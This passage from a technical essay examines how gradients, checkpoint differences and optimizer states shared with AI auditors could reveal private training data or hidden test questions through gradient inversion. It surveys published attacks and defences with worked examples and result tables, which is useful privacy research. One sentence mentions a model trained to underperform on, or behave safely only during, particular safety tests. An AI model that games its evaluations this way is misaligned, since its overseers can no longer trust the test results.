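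noisy sum − canaries' gradients = other people's gradients + noise

An auditor might also try to invert what remains of an update after subtracting the gradients they know, but this is an inference, because Steinke and colleagues use the updates only to detect canaries. The remainder would also normally mix the gradients of many people. The worst case is an auditor who knows every example except one. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) call this attacker an informed adversary in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026), the subtraction leaves this attacker with one record's clipped gradient plus noise, or just noise if the record was not in the training data.

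In the earlier private example, (3, −1) with the label 2, the gradient was (−4.5, 1.5) for the weights and −1.5 for the bias. Clipping it to a length of 1 gives about (−0.90, 0.30) and −0.30. The auditor can still divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get (3, −1), because clipping shrinks every entry by the same factor. If DP-SGD then adds noise of (0.6, −0.8) and 1.1, which are ordinary draws when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the auditor gets about (−0.30, −0.50) and 0.80. The division now gives about (−0.38, −0.62), which is far from the private input.

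Someone who sees many steps can partly average out the noise. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) tested this on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The attacker knew every training example except one and saw the noisy gradient from every step. The attack subtracted the known examples' gradients, then searched for one image that matched what remained across all the steps at once. It began to work well between ε = 100 and 1,000 for the digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for the photographs. At high values of ε, it was far more accurate than an attack using only the final model.

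Those values are much higher than developers normally accept. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, follow a common classification in which a guarantee is strong up to ε = 1, reasonable up to 10, and weak above that. Because a better attack might succeed where this one failed, they also calculate a minimum average error for any reconstruction, based on how many bits the training updates reveal about a record and how unpredictable such records were to begin with. The result applies even to an attacker who sees every update, knows all the other records and knows what the data generally look like. On four image datasets, the minimum error stayed above zero at reasonable values of ε and at some weak ones. Because it is an average, it does not guarantee that every record is equally safe.

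Boenisch and colleagues show why some records are more exposed than others. DP-SGD clips each example's whole gradient, but an attacker can recover an input from the gradient of one neuron. If most of an example's gradient is concentrated in that neuron, the noise there is small compared with the signal.

Noise also weakens the attack more when the remainder contains several people's examples. In the TIGER experiments, the highest noise level reduced the score to 71.1 for a single passage and to 19.4 for a batch of eight. Kalikman and colleagues did not choose these noise levels to meet a particular ε, so the scores don't show how well the attack would do against a formal guarantee.

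### Secret test questions on the developer's machines

Auditors also have information to keep secret, such as the questions in a safety test. If a developer sees the questions, the questions could end up in the model's training data, and later scores would mean little. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could also train a model to do badly on particular tests, or to behave safely only on those tests.

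With an ordinary interface, the developer's servers receive the auditor's questions as plain text, so the developer doesn't need to invert gradients to read them. Inversion becomes a threat when the auditor hides the questions but the developer can still see gradients computed on them. The developer would be a stronger attacker than most auditors because it already has the weights.

One way to hide a question is to run the model's first few layers on the auditor's own computer and send the developer only the resulting activations. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, tested how well such a split protects a client's text. They split GPT-2 in half and gave an observer the public weights of the first half. The observer tried to reconstruct 256 passages of 32 tokens each, first from the activations alone and then from both the activations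 and the gradients of the loss with respect to them.

| What the observer saw | Tokens recovered | Passages recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 94.2% | 13.7% |
| Activations and gradients | 97.4% | 37.8% |

The gradients helped because the target at each position is the next token in the text, so the gradient there contains some information about that token. The observer had already recovered most of the text from the activations, and the gradients corrected many of the few remaining errors. One defence, which mixed each activation with a decoy, reduced exact recovery to at most 1.5% of passages, but the observer still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens, which would often be enough to reveal a test question.

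A fine-tuning test could expose the auditor's examples in another way. Even if the examples were hidden, a developer who received the fine-tuned weights could subtract the original weights from them. The difference would have the same form as a FedAvg message, with the auditor as the client. This is an inference from the attacks on federated learning.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced double-blind tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model. Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). The tests ran inside a secure enclave, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an AI auditing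 institute, used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried a similar system in 2024, but only with a public model and public data.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) does not list gradients among the pilots' outputs. The general design it describes sends overall scores to the evaluator. In the AILuminate test, AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. The pilots therefore neither created a risk of gradient inversion nor tested protection against it.

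The same system could in principle support gradients, and it lets the two sides agree on who receives each result. Inversion would reveal nothing new if only the auditor received the gradients on its questions, but if Google received them, it could try to reconstruct the questions. The pilots still required some trust in Google because, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge, the evaluators could not inspect all the code that ran the model, and Google's own services helped verify the enclave.

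### The question that separates the cases

In each case, anyone who sees the gradient but does not know the whole input, including the target, may be able to learn the missing part by inversion.

| Gradient computed on | Who sees it without knowing the whole input? | What could inversion reveal? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own complete example | Nobody | Nothing new | Follows from the definition |
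| The auditor's text plus a hidden prompt | The auditor | The prompt | Reasoning from attacks on federated clients |
| The developer's test set or user logs | The auditor | The questions or conversations | Demonstrated in federated learning |
| A known input with a hidden target or reward | The auditor | The answer or score | Demonstrated for class labels; reasoning for rewards |
| Canaries and other people's data | The auditor | Other people's examples | Demonstrated with one unknown example and very weak privacy |
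| The auditor's secret questions | The developer | The questions | Demonstrated for clients' text in split models; reasoning for audits |

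## Per-batch gradients from a training run

If a developer logs the gradients from a training run and gives them to an auditor, the auditor is in the same position as the server in federated learning. The auditor might want the log to find the batches that taught the model a harmful behaviour, or to check that the developer trained on the data it declared. Each logged gradient comes from a batch that the auditor did not choose and may never have seen. The batch affects the gradient directly, not only through the weights, so the information argument that covers auditor-chosen inputs does not apply.

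The auditor also needs the weights at which the developer computed the gradient, which it can take from a checkpoint saved at that step. If it has the starting weights, every gradient and the optimizer's settings, it could instead compute the weights at any step by repeating the updates. The attacks are the same whether the developer logged the gradient or the auditor rebuilt it from saved states.

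Ordinary training logs keep only the length of each gradient, a single number that reveals very little about the batch. Full gradients take up a lot of space for a large model. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a language model with about a trillion weights, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million, which is about 231,000 steps. At two bytes per entry, one gradient would fill 2 terabytes and the full set about 460,000 terabytes. The developer of such a model would probably keep gradients from only a few steps, but a hospital could easily log every gradient of a small classifier.

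### Mixing and peeling

In a very small model, adding up gradients can hide the examples completely. Suppose the developer trains the neuron with weights (0.5, 1) and bias 0 on two private examples and logs the sum of their gradients.

| | Prediction | Error | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = (3, −1), y = 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | (−4.5, 1.5) | −1.5 |
| x = (1, 1), y = 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |
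| Sum in the log | | | (−3, 3) | 0 |

The errors are equal and opposite, so the bias gradient is zero and the ratio is undefined. The weight gradient is 1.5 times the difference between the inputs. The auditor learns the direction in which the inputs differ, but not the inputs themselves. No attack could recover them from this gradient alone, because other batches produce the same one. For example, (2, 0) with the label 2.5 and (0, 2) with the label 0.5 also give a weight gradient of (−3, 3) and a bias gradient of 0.

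Gradients from a layer with more neurons can reveal the individual examples. Suppose the model also has a ReLU neuron with weights (1, 0) and bias −2, whose effect on the prediction is too small to change the figures above. Only (3, −1) activates it, so the auditor can recover that input by dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. The auditor then works out the label, computes this example's gradient for the original neuron, and subtracts it from the logged sum. That leaves (−3, 3) − (−4.5, 1.5) = (1.5, 1.5) for the weights and 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient again gives (1, 1), the other private input.

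Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, used this subtraction to attack large batches. They call the attack *peeling*, after a method for repairing data lost in transmission, in which the sender transmits combinations of the message's bits. A combination with only one unknown bit reveals that bit, and removing it from the other combinations may leave another with only one unknown. In the attack, each neuron acts as a combination of examples.

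Peeling recovers examples that simple division cannot. Each neuron splits the input space with a flat boundary, so it can isolate an example only if that example is on the outer edge of the batch. When the attacker subtracts that example, the ones behind it form the new edge.

The attacker has to tell real examples from mixtures before subtracting them, because a mistake would corrupt every later step. To do this, the attacker runs each candidate through its own copy of the model and checks whether any label would produce the bias gradients observed at the neurons that returned the candidate. A real example reproduces those gradients with its true label, but a mixture should not reproduce them with any label, so the attacker can confirm a recovery without seeing the original data.

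The table shows the share of each batch that a passive attacker recovered from one gradient.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Phone sensor readings | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

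The recovery rate falls sharply once too few neurons isolate an example for peeling to continue. In one batch of 256 images, five rounds of peeling recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images, 61 in total, before the process stalled. The images recovered early were unusual, often much darker than the rest, because they activated neurons that hardly any other image did. In a medical dataset, the patients with the most unusual records might therefore be the most exposed.

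These results apply only to networks that begin with a fully connected layer with ReLU, although any layers can come after it. Most image classifiers begin with convolutions, which Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave to future work, and language models begin by looking up token vectors, so the attack suits models of tabular records much better. The test network had only two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first, and its weights were random, so the experiments correspond to the first entry in a training log. The calculations used 64-bit numbers, but developers usually train with 16 or 32 bits. At that precision, rounding errors could build up as the attacker subtracts one example after another.

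### What an auditor loses by not setting the weights

A federated server can improve these results by choosing the weights. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi set the biases so that more neurons would isolate an example, and they recovered over 90% of batches of several hundred examples on many of their datasets.

In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered all 2,048 records in a client's sample of census income data within 11 rounds and could certify all of them by the twelfth. Certification matters most for tables of numbers, because people can often tell when a photograph is garbled but not when a row of figures is false.

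Their server gives 1,000 neurons the same weights but different biases. Two neighbouring neurons then respond to the same records, except for any in a thin slice of the input space between their boundaries. The server rescales the two gradients and subtracts one from the other, which leaves only the contribution of the records in the slice. If the slice holds one record, the result points in the same direction in every round, even though the server changes the later layers between rounds. If it holds several, the direction changes with their mixture, and the server divides the slice further.

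An auditor reading a log cannot do any of this, because the run is over and the developer used its own weights to compute each gradient. The auditor would have the server's power if the developer agreed to recompute gradients on the same hidden batch at weights the auditor supplied.

### The rank limit for language models

The main passive attack on text has been the span test, which stops working when a batch contains too many tokens. The limit depends on the layer's width d, the number of coordinates in its input vectors. The gradient's *rank*, or number of independent directions, is at most d, so every token in the vocabulary passes the test once the batch contains d independent token vectors.

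Kimi K2 has a width of 7,168 and trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Two sequences contain 8,192 tokens, which is already over the limit. A full batch contains about 16,000 sequences, or 67 million tokens, which is more than 9,000 times the width. The model's attention layers also compress each vector before forming queries, which lowers the limit further.

In Kimi K2 and many other recent models, the vector entering the first layer depends only on the token, not its position, so a second "the" adds no new direction to the count. From the second layer on, each vector also reflects the text before it, so repeated tokens usually count separately. At pretraining scale, repetition makes no practical difference, because a batch of 67 million tokens contains far more than 7,168 different ones.

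The rank limit makes the span test fail, but the gradient may still contain the text. With a vocabulary of about 160,000, specifying a token takes just over 17 bits, so specifying a batch of 67 million tokens takes about 1.2 billion bits. The gradient has about a trillion entries, so by this count it has room for the whole batch many times over. Much of that room could be redundant or lost to rounding, and nobody has shown how to extract a batch of this size. But a developer cannot rule out recovery just by comparing the number of tokens with the width.

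### Text recovery near and beyond the limit

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, show that an attack can still recover text when the span test becomes unreliable. Their attack has three stages:

1. It makes a shortlist of tokens. An attention layer has several *heads* that work in parallel, each with its own slice of the query matrix. SOMP scores every token by how well it fits the gradient of each head's slice and how consistent the fit is across heads. It also uses patterns of near-zero values in another layer's gradient. The shortlist has up to 3,200 tokens.
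2. It builds candidate texts one token at a time, keeping a few of the best partial texts at each step. It favours texts that are fluent and fit the second layer's gradient, and penalises repetition.
3. It computes a gradient for each finished candidate and picks the candidate that best matches the batch's gradient. It then subtracts the part that this candidate explains and picks another, until it has as many texts as the batch.

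The last stage of SOMP resembles peeling, except that the candidates may contain mistakes. When Li and Li removed this stage, the scores fell more than when they removed any other part of the attack. SOMP treats the fit with a span as one clue among several instead of a pass-or-fail test. The final comparison uses the gradient values, which can differ between texts even when the span rules nothing out.

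They tested the attack on GPT-J-6B, a language model with a width of 4,096, using film reviews of up to 512 tokens. They compared it with their own version of DAGER, the attack that introduced the span test.

| Reviews in the batch | Maximum number of tokens | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,048 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 8,192 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

A score of 100 means perfect recovery. Li and Li label these scores ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order. But in their appendix they label the same figures for 4 and 8 reviews ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring tokens. The comparison between the attacks holds under either label, but the scores are hard to compare with those in other papers.

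DAGER already did poorly on batches of four reviews, which together cannot exceed half the rank limit. It did well on single reviews, so the problem was mixing several long texts, not the length of each. SOMP probably scored higher on 16 reviews than on 8 because its search was more thorough, since Li and Li keep twice as many partial texts for the larger batch. In a separate test on batches of eight, keeping 12 partial texts instead of 2 raised the score from 37.1 to 79.3, so the gradient still contained much of what the weaker search missed.

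The largest batches had 128 reviews of up to 512 tokens each, or at most 65,536 tokens. Many reviews are shorter, but an average of only 32 tokens would be enough to match the width of both models in this test, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B, which is 4,096. These batches were therefore almost certainly past the rank limit in the second layer, where repeated words count separately. Li and Li report that SOMP still recovered "meaningful text", but they give the scores for these batches only in a plot. The result is good evidence that some text can be recovered beyond the rank limit, but it doesn't establish how much.

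SOMP also works on the total of several updates. Li and Li gave it the change in GPT-2's weights after a client made between 2 and 20 passes over film reviews. The score for individual tokens stayed above 93 in every setting. DAGER had scored about 95 in a similar test, so combining a few dozen steps gives little protection against either attack. If a developer logs one total for every few steps, that is unlikely to hide a small dataset.

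Noise does more to stop the attack. For single reviews on GPT-2, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to each gradient entry cut the token score to 78.1, and noise ten times as large cut it to 26.7. TIGER, the later version of the span attack, scored 94.1 at the higher noise level, although on a different model and much shorter texts.

The attack took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card to recover 16 reviews from a GPT-2 gradient. But a batch for Kimi K2 has about a thousand times as many tokens as the largest SOMP batch, and the model has more than a hundred times as many weights as Qwen3-8B. SOMP would have to build and compare candidates for about 16,000 long documents. Nothing published suggests that it could recover a useful part of such a batch, but there is also no proof that it could not.

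### The dispute over realistic conditions

Image researchers disagree about whether gradient inversion works on realistic models. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Hoseini and colleagues (2025) attacked five modern classifiers by gradient matching, under unusually good conditions for the attacker, with a single ImageNet photograph per gradient and a known label. Only the Swin-T reconstructions had recognisable structure, and they became noise with two photographs per gradient. Reconstructions from ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T showed little more than overall colour, and those from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 showed almost nothing.

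They attribute many earlier successes to convenient settings. One such setting involves *batch normalisation*, which rescales a layer's values by their mean and variance over the batch, so that each example affects the gradients of the others. Researchers often avoided this by running the model in inference mode, where it uses fixed averages instead. ResNet-18, an older classifier, leaked in inference mode but not in ordinary training, although a version with the normalisation in a different place leaked in both. The attack worked on YOLOv8-nano, which locates objects in photographs, only after Valadi and colleagues had simplified the network and switched it to inference mode.

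An auditor may be able to remove the obstacle that batch normalisation creates by calculating the batch's mean from two successive checkpoints. The model keeps a running average of the batch means, which it might update as 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the new batch's mean. If the checkpoints contain the values 2.0 and then 2.1, the batch's mean must have been (2.1 − 0.9 × 2.0) / 0.1 = 3. Valadi and colleagues used the same calculation in their strongest attack on ResNet-18.

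Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about realistic systems in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. They reviewed published federated systems and software to find typical settings, and chose batches of 16 to 64, untampered weights and no special knowledge of the clients' data. Most of their tests used ResNet10, a small convolutional classifier.

Fan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed because their searches were poor. A ResNet10 for handwritten digits has 4.9 million weights, while a batch of 64 digits has about 50,000 pixels, so the gradient supplies roughly 97 equations for every unknown. They also examined a standard attack that stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2. Adding noise to the true image changed its gradient by less than 0.1, even when the noise was twice as strong as the difference they would allow between two similar images, so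 the search had stopped well short of a match.

Their own attack, FedLeak, matches only the larger half of the gradient's entries and damps any step that would overshoot. They measured the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as pixel errors shrink. They consider an image meaningless below 10 and the risk of recognisable reconstruction highest at 20 or above. On ImageNet, FedLeak scored 20.1 for batches of 16 and 19.0 for batches of 64. On microscope images of lung and colon tissue, it scored 18.4 and 16.1.

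The scores fell when each client took 12 steps before sending an update. In this setting, FedLeak scored 13.6 on the tissue images, and three volunteers judged that 20.4% of its reconstructions strongly resembled the originals, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack.

Much of this disagreement is about which models count as realistic. Fan and colleagues found that convolutional networks are the most common type in the federated systems they reviewed, while Valadi and colleagues tested larger and newer designs. A ResNet10 trained on tissue images may well leak training data even if a ConvNeXt-T trained on photographs does not.

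The results for vision transformers are harder to reconcile. FedLeak reached a PSNR of 15.6 on one with batches of 32 tissue images, whereas Valadi and colleagues recovered only noise from ViT-B/16 with a single photograph. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because PSNR is higher when an image has the right colours, and tissue images look much more alike than photographs do. Valadi and colleagues had a similar problem with structural similarity, which was 0.343 for ConvNeXt-T and 0.387 for Swin-T, although only Swin-T's reconstruction was recognisable.

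The two teams also disagree about what a failed attack means. Valadi and colleagues treat repeated failure as strong evidence that the gradient does not contain the image. To test this, they took small photographs and started the search from noisy copies of the true image. For several models, the search recovered an object only if about 40% of the pixels were already correct. With ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T, the candidate image sometimes moved away from the true image while its gradient came closer to the client's. But the true image produces exactly the client's gradient, so a search that ends at a different image with some mismatch has not found the best answer. That failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but not that the gradient lacks the information.

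Fan and colleagues' counting argument also has a gap, because many of the equations may be redundant. The theorem they cite for a unique solution covers networks that begin with fully connected layers, and they extend it to other designs only by analogy. Even if the solution is unique, finding it could take too long to be practical.

For a federated client, today's attacks may be a reasonable guide to the risk, at least for data that soon becomes outdated. But an auditor can store a log and try again when better attacks appear. Valadi and colleagues limit their conclusions to images, so their results don't show that a log of gradients from a language model is safe.

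### Early and late in training

Gradients from the start of training have leaked the most in experiments so far. Fan and colleagues attacked the first round of training on the tissue images. With batches of 32, FedLeak scored 19.6 when the weights were random and 17.7 when they came from a model pretrained on ImageNet. With batches of 64, it scored 18.3 and 16.1. After several rounds, the starting weights made hardly any difference. Fan and colleagues explain that a trained network's gradient changes less when the input changes, which leaves less information to guide the search. They still recovered images from gradients taken thousands of rounds into training.

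Training also changes how much each example contributes to the batch gradient, because an example that the model already fits well has a small gradient. In the one-neuron model, suppose the label of (1, 1) is 1.5 instead of 0. The model predicts this label exactly, so the example's gradient is zero. The logged sum is then (−4.5, 1.5) for the weights and −1.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (3, −1), which is the input of the batch's only other example.

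Something similar should happen in language models, although none of these experiments isolates the effect. The error signal for the correct next token is −0.01 if the model gives it a probability of 0.99, and −0.99 if the model gives it a probability of 0.01. Late in training, common phrases therefore contribute little to the gradient compared with unusual names and numbers, which are often the details a developer most needs to keep private.

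Division can still recover an example whose gradient is small, because shrinking every entry by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged. Recovery becomes harder when noise, rounding or larger gradients from the rest of the batch obscure the example's contribution.

### What the developer logs

Large training runs divide each batch among many processors, or *workers*. Each worker computes a gradient on its share, often a few sequences at a time, and the system averages the results before updating the weights. The number of sequences an auditor has to separate depends on when in this process the developer records the gradient.

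Suppose 1,024 workers share a batch the size of Kimi K2's. The table compares the possible logs from that run with those from a fine-tuning run on the same model, which uses an invented but plausible batch of eight short conversations.

| Logged gradient | Sequences | Tokens | Tokens divided by the width of 7,168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining sequence | 1 | 4,096 | 0.6 |
| One worker's share | 16 | about 65,500 | 9 |
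| Whole pretraining batch | about 16,000 | 67 million | over 9,000 |
| Small fine-tuning batch | 8 | 4,000 | 0.6 |

In a model of this width with ordinary attention layers, the gradient of a single sequence falls below the rank limit. One worker's share of the batch has about as many tokens as SOMP's largest batch could have. Logging gradients before they are averaged therefore gives an attacker many smaller batches, within or near the range researchers have tested, instead of one far beyond any published attack.

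FedLeak shows how much averaging can help against gradient inversion. When each client took 12 steps on batches of 16, the attack's results became much worse if the attacker saw only the combined update of two clients. With three clients, a total of 576 images, the attack stopped working. Fan and colleagues regard combining updates under encryption as burdensome for federated clients, but a developer's own system already averages its workers' gradients at every step, so it only has to avoid keeping the separate ones.

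Fine-tuning deserves more caution than pretraining. Its batches usually contain far fewer tokens, and the examples are more likely to come from customers, patients or paid experts than from public web pages. Developers also often make several passes over a fine-tuning set, so each example appears in several batches alongside different examples, which gives an auditor more than one gradient to compare.

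A gradient averaged over a large batch can still reveal a trait that all the examples share. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to infer such traits from gradients and found that larger batches made the inference easier. Averaging over more examples cancels more of their differences but leaves the effect of the shared trait. Combining the classifier's estimates from several rounds made the attack more accurate still. Examples in a shuffled pretraining batch rarely share a private trait, but those in a fine-tuning run on one hospital's records might. An auditor with a log of that run could learn something about the hospital's patients as a group without reconstructing any single record.

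## Checkpoints and optimizer states from a training run

Few developers would log every gradient from a large model's training, but the checkpoints and optimizer states they save contain information about those gradients. An auditor can calculate the gradient of a single batch exactly from some pairs of these files, and every attack on logged gradients then applies. Other files give the auditor only a mixture of gradients from many batches.

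### Why an auditor would receive them

An auditor might want checkpoints to confirm that a developer trained a model as declared. In the *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) scheme, the developer saves checkpoints during training. A verifier repeats some of the training between them and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), each entry in the training record holds the weights, the indices of the examples that led to them, and auxiliary information such as the optimizer state, which the verifier needs to resume training from a checkpoint.

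Such a check can expose training data only if the verifier doesn't already have it. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) test a version in which the verifier has the data. They divide a run into segments of 50 steps. After each pass over the data, the developer publishes a hash of that pass's checkpoints, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the files. The verifier picks segments at random and, for each one, receives the starting weights and optimizer state, the list of batches, and the final weights. It then repeats the 50 steps on the agreed dataset. Inverting a gradient from these files would return only examples the verifier already has.

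If a developer fabricated a share s of the run, the chance that k randomly chosen segments all miss the fabricated part is at most (1 − s)ᵏ. With ten segments and 30% of the run fabricated, this bound is about 3%, and 2% to 4% of such runs passed in the tests. With 10% fabricated, between 31% and 47% passed. To catch 95% of those runs, an auditor would have to check 29 segments. The tested models had at most about 500,000 weights.

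Nguyen and colleagues also tried to check runs using only about 15 summary numbers per step, such as the loss and the length of the gradient, which reveal far less. The verifier could detect a developer who flipped the signs of 30% or more of the gradient entries from these numbers alone, but needed checkpoints to detect one who skipped part of the training and filled the gap with slightly altered statistics from earlier steps.

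Other schemes give the verifier checkpoints but only part of the training data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes one in which the developer submits checkpoints, along with indices and hashes of the training data, and sends the examples only for the steps the verifier chooses to check. The verifier then has weights from before and after training on examples it has never seen.

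Researchers have proposed similar checks for regulators and treaties. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that producing a convincing record without running the declared training should be infeasible. Because developers are unlikely to hand over such records, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes rerunning the training segments inside a data centre that both sides trust. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) replaces the records with a cryptographic proof that hides the examples, gradients and optimizer states, so the verifier cannot run an inversion attack on them.

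Auditors can also use checkpoints to test a developer's claim that it has removed a dangerous capability or deleted someone's data, by comparing the model before and after. Checkpoints also help researchers trace where a behaviour came from. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used 154 checkpoints from each of 18 training runs to estimate how far individual examples moved a model towards its final weights. Literature was more influential early in training, and science and technology were more influential later.

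The auditor can do some of this work just by querying the checkpoints, as in Charnock and colleagues' black-box access. Without the weights, it cannot calculate the difference between checkpoints, but it can still learn something about the data. Choi and colleagues detect training examples from the way models temporarily overfit to data they were just trained on. An auditor who has a candidate document and can see token probabilities could look for a checkpoint that predicts the document unusually well. Finding one would suggest that the developer trained on the document, and roughly when.

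### What a checkpoint difference contains

Suppose a developer trains the neuron with weights (0.5, 1) and bias 0 by plain SGD, at a learning rate of 0.1. The first batch is the private example x = (3, −1) with the label y = 2. Its gradient is (−4.5, 1.5) for the weights and −1.5 for the bias, so the step moves the weights to (0.95, 0.85) and the bias to 0.15. An auditor with both checkpoints subtracts the earlier from the later and gets a weight change of (0.45, −0.15) and a bias change of 0.15. Dividing the weight change by the bias change gives (3, −1), the private example. The learning rate cancels in the division, so the auditor doesn't need to know it.

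The second batch is the private example (1, 2), also labelled 2.

| | Weights | Bias | Change in weights | Change in bias | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 1) | 0 | | | |
| After step 1, on (3, −1) | (0.95, 0.85) | 0.15 | (0.45, −0.15) | 0.15 | (3, −1) |
| After step 2, on (1, 2) | (0.87, 0.69) | 0.07 | (−0.08, −0.16) | −0.08 | (1, 2) |
| Both steps together | | | (0.37, −0.31) | 0.07 | (5.3, −4.4) |

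An auditor with all three checkpoints recovers both inputs, but one with only the first and last gets a mixture. This mixture is similar to what a single batch of both examples would give, but not identical, because a checkpoint difference is a sum of gradients at weights that change during training. Here, the first step raised the error on the second example from 0.5 to 0.8.

A FedAvg server has the same difficulty. *NL-SME* (2025) points out that a client's total update need not point in the same direction as a gradient computed at the weights the server sent out. Whether an auditor has this difficulty depends on how often the developer saved checkpoints. If the developer saved one at every step, the auditor has each batch's gradient separately.

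Most schedules are much sparser. The Pythia models that Nishida and colleagues studied have checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Each batch held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the first two intervals each cover a single batch of about 2 million tokens, while each 1,000-step interval combines 1,000 batches, or about 2 billion tokens. Pythia's training data is public, so recovering it would harm nobody, but a developer with private data could follow the same schedule.

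Nishida and colleagues also tested how much weight changes within an interval matter. They calculated each example's contribution exactly, then again as if the developer had processed every example in the interval at the starting checkpoint. On a 70-million-weight model, the two sets of values correlated at 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 0.81 between steps 10,000 and 11,000, and 0.95 between steps 100,000 and 101,000. Late in training, an attacker may therefore lose little by not knowing the intermediate weights, and the bigger obstacle is that the difference between checkpoints combines 1,000 batches.

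These calculations all assume SGD. Under Adam, which corrects its two running averages for the fact that both start at zero, the first step is

Δw = −η · g / (|g| + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Any gradient entry much larger than ε moves its weight by almost exactly η, up or down. For the gradient (−4.5, 1.5) and −1.5, Adam moves the weights to about (0.6, 0.9) and the bias to about 0.1. The ratio of the changes is (1, −1), from which the auditor learns that the first feature was positive and the second negative. Countless other examples would have produced the same step.

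Later steps are harder still to interpret, because each one also depends on earlier batches. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that different training histories can produce the same final update under Adam. Reversing the update would require the optimizer's intermediate states, which federated servers do not receive.

Shi and colleagues' own attack gets around this by tampering with the model before training. A malicious server plants an adapter, a small trainable module, in which each neuron responds to at most one of the client's examples over the whole run, so the updates never mix. Across four language models, they reconstructed 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning examples closely in meaning. An auditor could do the same by supplying the adapter for a fine-tuning run on the developer's private data, but not by reading checkpoints from a finished run.

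### Finding substitutes for fine-tuning data

Anyone can get one pair of checkpoints without asking, because many developers publish both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it while keeping the fine-tuning data private. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, asked how much the difference between the two reveals about that data. Their method, SELECT, searches public text for examples that would have changed the base model in the same direction. It works in four steps:

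1. It gathers a pool of public texts, such as Wikipedia passages. For a classification task, it uses the fine-tuned model to label them.
2. It draws a straight line from the base weights to the fine-tuned weights and treats points along it as stand-ins for the missing checkpoints.
3. It computes each text's parameter gradient at these points. To save computation, it uses only the model's last layer and compresses the result to 4,096 numbers.
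4. It picks texts one at a time so that their combined update points as closely as possible towards the fine-tuned weights.

The last step has to consider the texts together. When Morris and colleagues took the texts with the best individual match, they got many near-duplicates. A news classifier trained on that selection reached 48% accuracy, much worse than one trained on randomly chosen texts.

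The table compares models trained on 1,000 random texts, on 1,000 texts that SELECT chose, and on the true fine-tuning data. The last two rows give perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Task | Random texts | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, four topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
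| IMDB, positive or negative reviews (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web documents, Llama 3.2 3B (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Web documents, Llama 3.2 1B (perplexity) | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

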